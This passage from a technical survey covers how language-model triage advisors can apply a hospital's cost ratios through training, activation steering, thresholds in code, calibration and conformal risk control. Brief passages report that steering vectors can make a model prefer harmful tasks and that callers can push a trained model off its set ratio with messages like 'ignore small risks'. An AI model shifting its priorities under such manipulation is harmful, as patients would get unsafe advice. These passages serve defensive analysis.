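If nobody can state a priority as a number, developers can train a model on people's decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients, choosing which patient should receive a single donor kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers trained four open models on the first 30 decisions from all 132 people, 3,960 examples in total, and tested them on the last ten from each person.

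In one version people had to choose a patient, and in the other they could also flip a coin. The table shows how often each model predicted the person's decision:

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
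| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

The untrained models captured little of these people's priorities, given that guessing between two patients would be right half the time. Training on a few thousand examples helped a lot. But a decision tree, a simple list of branching questions, did as well as the best language model, and anyone can read it. When a choice depends on three known facts, there is little reason to put people's priorities in a language model, where they are harder to inspect. A language model would be more useful if the facts had to be extracted from a doctor's notes, which this experiment didn't test.

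The models learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not which cases make them so. None of the models chose to flip a coin before training, and afterwards they chose it fairly often. But more than 60% of the time when they did, the person had picked a patient. When people did flip the coin, the models failed to do so more than 75% of the time. A triage model with the same problem would refer about the right number of patients, but often the wrong ones.

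This training also fixes one group's priorities in the model. Someone who thinks drinking habits should not affect who gets a kidney can't opt out by changing the prompt. A hospital would have to decide whether it endorses these priorities, as it would with any priorities inferred from past choices.

### Steering the model's internal activity

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Researchers find a pattern $v$ that goes with some trait and add it to the activations $h$ at one layer:

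$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The multiplier $c$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $c$ reverses its direction. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) notes that a few examples are enough to find such a pattern, whereas fine-tuning by reinforcement learning needs large datasets and costs more.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, applied this to risk preferences in Gemma 2 9B. They had the model choose between two gambles, each with different chances of winning $0, $50 or $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this 3,000 times. They measured the model's preference for each gamble by how often it kept that gamble. They then recorded the model's activations as it processed each gamble and used a regression to find the activation pattern that best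 predicted the measured preference.

Adding the pattern made the model more willing to gamble in choices such as $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and subtracting it made the model more careful. A pattern based on the model's answers about how much it would pay for each gamble also worked. A simpler one, based on the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect.

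As well as the model's choices, the pattern changed its ratings of how risky 150 real activities were, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. When steered strongly towards risk, the model described stealing a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. When steered away from risk, it wrote only that the theft was not ethical.

This is a serious problem for an advisor, because a hospital that wants more caution should lower the threshold and leave the medical estimate alone. If steering also raises the model's estimate of the danger, the caution is counted twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold. Willingness to gamble is also different from a cost ratio. A 5% chance of $100 is worth $5 on average, so the expected-cost rule values it the same as a certain $5, however bad a missed case is.

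In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a Gemma model chose between two tasks. Adding a preference pattern to the description of one task and subtracting it from the other raised the share of choices for the former from about 1% to about 99%. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. But the preference pattern worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other benign, so someone with access to the model could use it to make the model prefer harmful tasks.

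Strong steering also damages the answers. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tested steering on summaries with 13 models and found that large multipliers caused repetition and false statements. Combining steering with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), almost no method had both a stronger effect than a plain prompt and fewer side effects. The result depended somewhat on which side effects mattered most, but it is a good reason to try a prompt first.

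One advantage of a multiplier is that it can vary continuously. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this to set several values at once, correcting for the effect that changing one value can have on another. But no multiplier inherently corresponds to a 5:1 cost ratio, so a clinic would have to try different strengths, measure the revealed ratio at each, and repeat the work for every new model. Zhu and colleagues also found that the best layer to steer differed between choices and risk ratings. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't give for their closed models.

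### What training costs

The computing cost depends heavily on whether one model can serve every priority. Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each measured the time that different methods took on graphics processors:

| Method | GPU hours in Yang and colleagues | GPU hours in Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each set of weights | 1,477 (5 sets) | 102 (11 sets) |
| Blending two models, each trained for one quality | 623 | 19 |
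| Rewards-in-Context | 153 | 20 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | – | 9 |

The two columns come from different set-ups, so only figures within the same column can be fairly compared. In both set-ups, training one adaptable model took far less compute than training a separate model for each set of weights.

Yamin and colleagues also trained on a small scale. Each run used one graphics processor and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, called an *adapter*. The training cases came from 150 records, and code produced the correct actions. A hospital could generate similar examples cheaply, but it would still need reviewed cases to check the probabilities.

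Retraining may cost more over time than the original training. An adapter fits only one model, so when the hospital replaces that model, it has to train and test a new adapter. If the adapter is trained on a fixed trade-off, the hospital also has to retrain it whenever priorities change, which is too slow for a sudden shortage of beds.

Training can also weaken abilities that nobody meant to change. When Yang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, ordinary fine-tuning made the summaries more appealing but less faithful to the posts, and further training for several qualities did little to restore that faithfulness. In the coherent-decision study, models that also learned to spot a missing cost often applied costs less well when none were missing. The study's two measures wouldn't detect whether a model had become worse at medicine or at talking to a frightened patient, so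 a clinic needs to test those abilities before and after training.

Users can't see a priority that has been trained into a model's parameters. If a contractor trains a triage model to avoid referrals, the model may still act on a 1:1 ratio after the hospital writes 5:1 in the prompt. Training the model to apply whatever ratio it is given reduces this risk, because the model is supposed to take the ratio from text that people can read, but the hospital still has to test whether it does.

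A model that follows stated priorities will also follow harmful ones. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful settings, and that every method of this kind shares this weakness. A caller who types "ignore small risks, I hate hospitals" might push even a well-trained triage model far outside the hospital's range. The training examples should therefore include such messages, with targets that keep to the ratio the hospital set.

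## Applying a threshold outside the model

A hospital that doesn't trust a model to apply a cost ratio can have the model estimate only the probability of an emergency, then use a few lines of ordinary code to decide whether to send the patient in. The code applies the ratio exactly every time, which no prompt can guarantee. The advice can still be wrong if the model's estimate is wrong.

### From score to advice

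For our patient with blood in his urine, such a service would work like this:

1. The model reads his message and reports the probability that he needs emergency care, say 0.30. The question mentions neither costs nor actions.
2. The code looks up the hospital's ratio, 5:1, and the threshold that goes with it, 1/6.
3. Because 0.30 is above 1/6, the code selects the advice to go to the emergency department.
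4. The code saves the score, the ratio, the threshold, the advice, and the versions of the model and the question. If a clinician overrides the advice, it saves that too.

An auditor can check every decision from these records without rerunning the model. Because the scores don't depend on the ratio, the hospital can also test a new ratio on past calls before adopting it, for example by counting how many of last year's callers it would have sent in at 10:1. If the ratio were in the prompt, the hospital would have to rerun the model on every call.

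However, the code uses only the score. In the tests on four medical tasks, the models' decisions contained some information about the diagnosis that their reported probabilities lacked, and this design discards that information.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold is with the formula, which converts a 5:1 ratio to 1/6 without any data. That threshold is right only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

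The hospital can instead fit the threshold to reviewed cases. Clinicians go through a sample of past calls and decide which were emergencies, and the hospital then looks for the threshold that would have produced the lowest total cost. These are invented results for 1,000 calls, 60 of them emergencies, at a ratio of 5:1:

| Threshold on the model's score | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary trips | Total cost |
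|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 120 | 130 |
| 0.083 | 6 | 94 | 124 |
| 0.12 | 10 | 78 | 128 |
| 0.167 (from the formula) | 16 | 62 | 142 |

The formula does badly here because this model, like the one in earlier examples, reports half the true risk. A patient with a true risk of 0.20 gets a score of 0.10, which is below the threshold of 0.167, so the code wrongly keeps him at home. Halving the threshold to 0.083 sends him to the hospital. That lower threshold corresponds to a ratio of 11:1, so the hospital has to set 11:1 to get the decisions it wants at 5:1, as it does with a prompt.

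Yamin and colleagues call the converted figure the *best fixed utility ratio*. In their triage study, they calculated it for each of the 18 model configurations by finding the threshold with the lowest cost at a given target ratio. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so the same target could require different thresholds for different models. A hospital should publish both its 5:1 target and the 11:1 ratio it has set. Otherwise, an auditor who finds 11:1 in the code may think the hospital is more cautious than it is.

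The study chose its thresholds on the same cases it used to plot their results, so the plotted points show the best each model could have done with hindsight. A hospital would do somewhat worse on new patients.

The invented table also shows that a few cases can change which threshold has the lowest cost. Four of the emergencies have scores between 0.083 and 0.12. If one of them had been harmless, a threshold of 0.12 would have had the lowest cost. For this model, 0.12 corresponds to a true risk of 0.24, or a ratio of about 3:1. The total cost would hardly differ, but the hospital would be giving different advice to everyone with a score between 0.083 and 0.12.

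Moving the threshold doesn't correct the model's probabilities. If the patient asks how likely an emergency is, he will still get 10% instead of 20%. To correct them, the hospital could use the reviewed cases to fit a curve that converts each score into the risk observed at that score, and then apply the formula to the converted score. The same curve works for every cost ratio, whereas a fitted threshold has to be refitted when the ratio changes. But fitting the curve requires reviewed cases across the whole range of scores.

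### Language models as risk scorers

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on US census data. In the main task, the models used ten facts about a person, such as age and education, to estimate whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers first had each model choose between two lettered answers, and used the probability it gave to the letter for the higher income as the score. They also asked each model to state the probability as a number.

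The table shows how some of the models did on 160,000 people. The calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the observed frequency, after sorting the scores into ten bands.

| Model | AUROC, letter | Calibration error, letter | AUROC, number | Calibration error, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
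| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

A bad threshold can hide how well a model ranks people, as it did with Gemma 7B. The model ranked people about as well as the others did, but it gave nearly everyone a high score, so only 37% of its answers were right at the usual threshold of 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A higher threshold would have made much better use of its ranking.

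Two ordinary statistical models, trained on 1.5 million census records, were almost perfectly calibrated, and the better one also ranked people more accurately than any of the language models (AUROC 0.90). A hospital with plenty of past records in tables may not need a language model to produce the score. A language model is more useful when the facts are in a patient's own words.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with four models from 2023 and 2024 on 316 tasks from 31 datasets, in fields including medicine and finance. GPT-4o mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24, but its AUROC was above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than chance on others. On many tasks, the scores were either too high or too low across the whole range, an error that moving the threshold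 can correct.

Good performance on one question was weak evidence of good performance on another, even when the data came from the same people. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and the rest came from differences between questions within a dataset. A hospital that has checked how well a model spots heart attacks therefore can't assume that it will spot sepsis. The models' predictions of their own success were not reliable either.

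Newer models have the same problem. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested fast models that return a score instead of text. Their developers claim that the scores are well-calibrated probabilities. One model, Jev, had a calibration error of only 0.03 when it screened messages for harmful content, but 0.29 when it judged whether scientific papers were relevant to a query. It ranked cases well on both tasks.

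### Setting an error budget

Some organisations would rather limit one kind of error than name a cost ratio. Messoudi and Mansar cap the share of harmful items among those a system lets through. For a triage service, this would be the share of emergencies among the patients it keeps at home. The service would then keep as many patients at home as the cap allows.

The study compared three ways of finding the threshold. The naive rule assumes that the scores are calibrated and uses the budget itself as the threshold, so a 5% budget means a threshold of 0.05. The empirical rule uses reviewed cases to pick the threshold that avoids the most false alarms while keeping the observed error rate within the budget. The third rule, Learn Then Test, also uses reviewed cases but requires statistical evidence that the true error rate is within the budget.

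For each candidate threshold, Learn Then Test counts the reviewed patients the service would keep at home, $N$, and the emergencies among them, $K$. It then calculates how likely it would be to see $K$ or fewer emergencies if the true rate were exactly at the budget $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^{k}(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

A threshold passes if there would be at most a 10% probability of seeing so few emergencies when the true rate equals the budget. The method tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, stops at the first failure, and uses the highest threshold that passed. Suppose the budget is 5% and the service would keep 100 reviewed patients at home. If one of them had an emergency, the probability is 3.7% and the threshold passes. If two did, it is 11.8% and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate of 2% is below the budget.

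The researchers applied each rule to 47 combinations of model and dataset at six budgets, or 282 settings in all:

| Rule | Settings with a threshold they could evaluate | Share of these over budget on new cases | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 73 percentage points |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 9 percentage points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 3 percentage points |

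The empirical rule went over budget about half the time because it picks thresholds that barely meet the budget on the reviewed cases. On new cases, the error rate is about as likely to be above the budget as below it.

The naive rule could be too lenient or too strict. With a 15% budget on one moderation dataset, the model Span-01 let through 95% of the harmless messages under this rule, but 61% of all the messages it let through were harmful. On another dataset, Jev let through only 69% of the harmless messages under the naive rule, compared with 97% under Learn Then Test, which stayed within the budget.

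Learn Then Test often finds no acceptable threshold. At a 5% budget, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations. When it finds none, the system has to take the cautious action for everyone. A moderation service might tolerate this for a while, but in triage it means sending every caller to hospital, which an emergency department couldn't tolerate.

A budget of this kind can also mislead when emergencies are rare. In the study's datasets, 44–67% of the cases were the kind the system was meant to catch. But if only one caller in a hundred has an emergency, a service that keeps everybody at home has an error rate of 1% and meets a 5% budget. Even with a budget of 0.2%, a service that keeps 8,000 of 10,000 callers at home could miss 16 of the 100 emergencies.

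The budget also doesn't set a limit on unnecessary trips. A hospital that uses such a budget should calculate the cost ratio implied by the resulting threshold and consider whether anyone would defend that ratio.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

A budget for the share of emergencies missed avoids the problem with rare emergencies. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that can enforce one. Applied to triage, it uses only the reviewed emergencies. If there are $n$ of them and a threshold would miss $k$, the threshold is acceptable when

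$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

and the hospital uses the highest acceptable threshold. The added 1 treats the next emergency as if the service were certain to miss it. With a 5% budget and 99 reviewed emergencies, the threshold may miss up to four. With 19, it may miss none. With fewer than 19, no threshold is acceptable, because even a perfect record gives more than 5%.

The chance of missing the next emergency is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, however badly calibrated the scores are, if two assumptions hold. The reviewed emergencies and the next one must be *exchangeable*, which means that they are effectively drawn at random from the same pool. The loss must also never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. Missed emergencies meet this condition, since lowering the threshold never makes the service keep a patient at home whom it would otherwise have sent in.

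As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the guarantee holds on average over both the new case and the sample of reviewed cases. Some hospitals will draw an unlucky sample and get a threshold that misses too many emergencies. If scores don't tie, a hospital that uses 19 emergencies and allows no misses has a 13.5% chance of getting a threshold that misses more than 10% of emergencies, twice the budget. With 99 emergencies and four allowed misses, the chance is 2.5%.

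Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of the growth pixels. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, tested it on another 781, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The method missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits were slightly over the target.

A hospital that sets its threshold once and uses it for a year needs to know that its own threshold is probably safe, more than it needs a guarantee about the average over all the samples it might have drawn. The test behind Learn Then Test provides this assurance but requires more evidence. To show with 90% confidence that a threshold misses at most 5% of emergencies, the hospital would need at least 45 reviewed emergencies with none missed, compared with 19 for the average guarantee from conformal risk control.

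The total loss and the share of emergencies among patients kept at home can both rise with caution, which breaks a condition of the original guarantee. A lower threshold reduces missed emergencies but adds unnecessary trips, so the total loss can rise or fall. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly. He proves weaker guarantees that depend on how much the result changes when one reviewed case is added or removed.

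These guarantees can be loose. One of his results covers any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero at the most cautious setting. With 101 candidate thresholds and 1,000 reviewed cases, it allows the average loss to exceed the target by up to about 7.5 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the margin is still 2.5 points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds a margin that shrinks at a similar rate, and shows that it disappears when the loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. A hospital that wants a formal guarantee will therefore usually do better to limit missed emergencies and use the cost ratio to choose among the thresholds that meet the limit.

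### How many cases to review

The number of emergencies in the sample matters much more than the number of calls. Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold, and reviewers then find 10 emergencies in a fresh sample. If the threshold catches all 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of emergencies it catches is 69% to 100%, so the service might still be missing three in ten. The next table assumes that one call in a hundred is an emergency and that the threshold catches every emergency in the sample.

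| Emergencies in the sample | Calls to review | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 83% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 93% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 96% |

The "modest sample of locally reviewed cases" that Yamin and colleagues propose therefore seems too small for a service where emergencies are rare. If the 64 emergencies in their main analysis were independent, the lower end of the interval would be 94%, but they cover only two illnesses, so they provide much less information than 64 different patients would.

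The hospital can save work by reviewing more of the calls with high scores, where most emergencies should be. Out of 10,000 calls, it might review the 1,000 with the highest scores and a random 500 of the other 9,000. Each of those 500 represents 18 calls, so an emergency among them counts as 18. Reviewers still need to check some low-scoring calls, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the model is missing a whole type of emergency.

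The outcomes of patients who stayed at home are also harder to get. A hospital knows what happened to the patients it brought in, but those it kept at home may have recovered, gone to another hospital or died. If the hospital fits its threshold only to patients who arrived, it leaves out the missed emergencies it most needs to count, so it has to phone a random sample of those who stayed at home.

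Even models built for prediction can misestimate the risk of rare events. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested three models for tabular data on simulated patients whose true risks the researchers knew. When 3% of patients had the event and the models learned from 3,000 cases, two were about as accurate on average as a standard statistical method. The third, TabICLv2, estimated the average risk at only 2.3–2.4%. Its developers had built in a fixed setting that makes its predictions more extreme, and a hospital would be unlikely to know about that setting.

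### When the patients or the model change

All these methods assume that a score means the same for future patients as it did for the reviewed ones. That assumption fails if emergencies become rarer and the model doesn't adjust its scores. For example, suppose a 5:1 threshold of 0.17 suits a well-calibrated model on the triage vignettes. On a phone line where one caller in a hundred has an emergency, Elkan's correction for base rates would raise that threshold to about 0.71.

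A hospital can notice such a change early by comparing each week's scores, and the share of callers it sends in, with those from the review period. This requires no follow-up calls, but it misses some changes. During an outbreak of a dangerous new infection, callers might report the same symptoms and get the same scores as before, even though far more of them are seriously ill. Only follow-up calls would reveal that, so the hospital should keep making them and refit the threshold when the results change. Messoudi and Mansar likewise warn that their guarantee would need periodic recalibration if the cases changed. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to cases that are not exchangeable, but a hospital would still need recent outcomes to know how far its patients had changed.

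A new version of the model can also change what a score means, even if the new version is better. Messoudi and Mansar compared a small model, Kev, before and after fine-tuning. On the task of filtering answers to programming questions, fine-tuning raised Kev's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.81 but raised its calibration error from 0.05 to 0.16. With a naive threshold of 0.15, the original version discarded no documents, while the fine-tuned version discarded 55% of the irrelevant ones. Of everything the fine-tuned version discarded, 16.7% was relevant.

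A threshold is specific to one model version, one reasoning level and one form of the question. The hospital should ask its supplier not to change the version without notice. Before switching versions, the hospital can run the new one on the same reviewed cases, refit the threshold and count how many patients would get different advice.

### When the scores are the problem

If a model gives only a few different scores, the hospital has only a few policies to choose from. For example, if the model rounds to the nearest 0.05, nobody has a score between 0.15 and 0.20, so every ratio from 4:1 to about 5.6:1 leads to the same advice. If a fifth of all callers score exactly 0.15, a small change in the ratio can send all of them in.

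Cruz and colleagues found that scores bunched severely when models answered with a letter. Models without instruction tuning gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, and instruction-tuned ones often gave scores close to 0 or 1, even when the outcome was uncertain. In the triage study, the weaker models gave probabilities within a narrow range. Before launch, the hospital should count how many different scores the model gives and measure the share of callers just above and below the threshold. Asking the model the question several times and averaging its answers may spread the scores out.

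The score can also change with the wording of the question. When Cruz and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Yi 34B for a number instead of a letter, its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.80, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 72% to 48%. The hospital can keep its own question fixed, but it can't control how patients describe their symptoms. It can rewrite some practice cases in different words and languages and count how often the new wording alone moves a patient's score across the threshold.

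A single threshold can also treat groups differently. With the letter format, two of the models Cruz and colleagues tested gave Black people lower scores than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. In Mixtral 8x22B, the average gap was 0.17. Suppose a triage model scored one group correctly and another 0.17 too low. Our patient, whose true risk is 0.30, would go to hospital if he belonged to the first group, but in the second he would score 0.13 and stay at home, as if the hospital gave less weight to missing his emergency. An overall calibration check could miss this, so the hospital has to compare scores with outcomes separately for each group.

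No threshold can make up for poor ranking. If a model's scores are unrelated to who has an emergency, the only way to catch 95% of emergencies is to send in about 95% of all callers. Span-01's scores were almost unrelated to the correct labels on one of Messoudi and Mansar's moderation datasets, where its AUROC was 0.57. On a test for malicious prompts its AUROC was 0.29, so it mostly ranked the cases backwards. Learn Then Test found no acceptable threshold for it on either at a 15% budget. A hospital should measure the AUROC on its own cases, separately for the main types of emergency where it has enough of them. If the model ranks one type badly, the hospital needs better information about those patients, another model or a nurse.

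### Advice with more than two options

One threshold on the probability of an emergency can't choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within two days and going to the emergency department. Suppose the hospital agrees on these costs for each combination:

| Advice | Patient needs nothing | Patient needs a doctor soon | Patient has an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 2 | 10 |
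| See a doctor within two days | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |
| Go to the emergency department | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model now has to report three probabilities, and the code calculates the expected cost of each option. Consider a patient with a 65% chance of needing nothing, a 30% chance of needing a doctor soon and a 5% chance of an emergency. The expected costs are 1.10 for staying at home, 0.50 for seeing a doctor and 0.89 for going to the emergency department, so he should see a doctor. Another patient has the same 5% chance of an emergency but a 95% chance of needing nothing. Her expected costs are 0.50, 0.59 and 0.95, so she should stay at home.

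This keeps the decision in code that anyone can check, but the hospital has to agree on nine costs instead of one ratio, the model has to get three probabilities right, and reviewers need enough cases of each kind to check those probabilities. The code can still choose only from the options on its list. It can't tell a patient with diabetes to test her ketones now and go to hospital if they are high unless someone has added that option and its costs. When clinicians override the service, the hospital should record what they advised instead, so that it can find recurring advice that is missing from the list and add it.

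## Combining the routes in one system

A service can combine a prompt, a trained model and a threshold in code, since each does one part of the work well. The service has to check whether anyone has stated a priority, obtain one if nobody has, estimate the probability, compute the action, explain it, and hand the case to a person when that is better than advising alone.

### One patient, with and without a priority

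Suppose our patient with blood in his urine contacts two clinics that use the same service. The first clinic has a ratio of 5:1 on file. The second installed the service last week and left the ratio blank.

| Step | Clinic with 5:1 on file | Clinic with a blank field |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a priority | Code finds 5:1 | Code finds nothing |
| Estimate the probability | Model reports 0.30 from the message alone | The same |
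| Obtain the priority | Nothing to do | Service asks one question |
| Compute the action | 0.30 is above 1/6, so send him in | Depends on the answer; with no answer, code applies a declared default of 5:1 and sends him in |
| Explain | States the risk and the clinic's ratio | Also says that the ratio is a default |
| Hand over | If a nurse's time costs less than the errors it would prevent | The same, and the clinic's manager gets a request to fill in the field |

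The estimate comes before the question because it makes the question much easier. Three in ten callers like this patient have an emergency, so the service only has to ask whether three missed emergencies would be worse than seven unnecessary trips. If so, he should go, and the service doesn't need the exact ratio.

One line of code can detect a blank field. Missing information is harder to detect when the priority is written in prose, as in a policy document or a manager's email, because the text may describe how serious one error is but not the other.

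### Recognising a missing cost

The training study on coherent decisions also tested whether small models notice such a gap. Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from the same cases. For the student who may drop out, the full version has one sentence on how much worse off the adviser is after unnecessary support and another on the loss from failing to help. To hide the first cost, the researchers replaced its sentence with "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The replacement is about as long as the original and also contains a number, so a model can't detect the gap from a shorter prompt or a missing number.

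Half of the cases were complete. The rest were split evenly among cases that lacked only the false-alarm cost, only the missed-case cost, or both. The model had to report a probability, label the case as one of the four kinds, and choose an action only if the case was complete.

| Version | Correct label | Correct label and, if complete, a coherent action |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 11–43% | At most 30% |
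| Untrained, with reasoning or worked examples | At most 87% | About 70% for the larger models |
| Trained, direct answer | 85% for Gemma E2B, at least 93% for the other five | 78–94% |
| Trained, showing its working | 59–93% | Lower than the trained direct answer for every model |

A program that labelled every case "complete" would get 50% of the labels right, so the untrained direct answers were worse than no check at all. A model with 11% correct labels must have mislabelled at least 78% of the complete cases, reporting gaps that did not exist, and it also missed real gaps.

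The trained models' results are impressive, but the task was clearly laid out. The prompt listed the four possibilities, which cued the model to look for a missing cost, and every stated cost came in a standard sentence about how much worse off one action leaves you. The experiment had no cases with wording like "err on the side of caution", which a real policy might use and which states a priority but gives no usable ratio.

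### Passing complete cases to a second model

Training one model both to estimate probabilities and to choose actions made it worse at choosing actions. On complete cases, the models trained to answer directly chose an action that contradicted their own probability estimate 12–27% of the time, and those that showed their working did so 9–50% of the time.

Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two trained models. The first, called a gate, gives a short answer. If a cost is missing, the gate names it and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to the second model, which was trained only on complete cases and writes out its reasoning. In 2–18% of the cases it received, the second model's answer contradicted the probability it had given.

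The combined system got 88–99% of all cases right for five of the six models. The exception was Gemma E2B, the only model whose gate scored below 93%. For Gemma E2B, the combined system came within two percentage points of the single trained model.

"Right" here means coherent, not accurate. The score also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a gate correctly labels 95% of complete cases and 95% of incomplete ones, and the second model handles 85% of its cases correctly. If half the cases are incomplete, the system scores 88%. In a hospital where 99% of cases arrive with a ratio, it scores 81%, because both models have to be correct on nearly every case.

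In the experiment, the researchers had two versions of each case, so when the gate passed a complete case to the second model, that model received it in the wording it had trained on. A hospital would need another step to rewrite the case, which could also introduce errors.

Yamin and colleagues did not test the system on asking for the cost it had found missing. They leave that to future work, along with tests of larger and closed models. Large models that already apply a stated ratio well may not need a second model, but applying a ratio well doesn't show that they can detect a missing one. A triage service can't stop at reporting that the cost of an unnecessary trip is missing while a patient waits, so it needs the question and the default from the example above.

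### Letting a calculation choose among many outcomes

A farmer choosing among seven crops faces many combinations of weather, prices and demand, and has no table of costs for them. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, had a language model build the table and left the choice to a calculation:

1. The model lists the unknown factors that matter and a few possible values for each.
2. It rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and code turns the ratings into probabilities.
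3. Code samples possible futures and pairs each with a crop. The model ranks these pairs by how well they serve the farmer's goal, and a standard statistical method turns the rankings into utilities.
4. Code averages the utilities for each crop and picks the highest.

The method picked the most profitable crop in 73.3% of 120 problems and the best stock in 64.2% of another 120. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model given a plain prompt, scored 33.3% and 35.0%, compared with about 30% for guessing.

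These results rest on less evidence than 240 problems would suggest, because each set contains every possible choice among the same seven crops or stocks over the same period. The best crop is an option in 63 of the 120 crop problems, so a method that simply chose it whenever it was available would score at least 52.5%. The probabilities also seem to have mattered little. In a version with fewer samples, replacing the model's forecasts with uniform ones lowered GPT-4's score on crops only from 60.0% to 58.3%.

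A successor, *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has the model list and weight the relevant attributes of each option, drop the trivial ones, add up the rest and pick the option with the highest total. With GPT-4o, it scored 76.7% on the crop decisions and 64.7% on the stock decisions. The two main versions of DeLLMa scored between 62% and 70% with GPT-4 but between 27% and 44% with GPT-4o, so a pipeline that works with one model can evidently fail with another. On 200 medical triage dilemmas that each specified a value to follow, such as fairness, DecisionFlow scored 79.3%, against 69.3% for a majority vote of three ordinary answers.

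*PlanU* (2025) reports that DeLLMa and several other methods did poorly on a much simpler choice between two stocks. One always earns 0.9, and the other has a 60% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing, so the first is clearly better on average, at 0.9 against 0.6. One likely reason for DeLLMa's trouble is that rankings record the order of outcomes but not the size of the gaps between them. If the outcomes 1, 0.9 and 0 are assigned equally spaced utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the risky stock looks better, at 0.6 against 0.5.

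That weakness matters for triage, where the decision depends on how much worse one error is than another. In DeLLMa the model also supplies the values. Its rankings agreed with those of human annotators, who were the paper's authors, 65–70% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 77.5% of the time. So a default priority can return through the third step and look like the result of a calculation. A hospital could keep the other three steps and replace the third with costs it has agreed on. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) does the reverse by giving the model an explicit utility function and relying on the model to maximise it, which the model could do incorrectly.

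*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for moving the calculation outside the model. In a simulated coding task with known probabilities, a standard algorithm using the model's own estimates took 29.9 minutes per task, the same as with the true probabilities. When the model chose each step itself, it took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. The model's estimates were good enough, so the extra time came from how it acted on them.

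The computed action also has to be carried out. Vatsa and Eiers tested this on simulated customers with faulty phones, using an open model, Qwen3.8-27B:

| How the model received the computed policy | Problems solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31 | 18.4 |
| As a checklist in the prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| As a checklist with the exact wording of each message | 99 | 19.4 |
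| Code sent the messages, and the model handled the rest | 102 | 4.9 |

In another of their tests, code could only suggest when a coding agent should stop, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions. The phone results are weaker evidence of the value of optimising, since most of the benefit came from making every check, and making the checks in random order still solved 97 problems.

### Following a published decision tree

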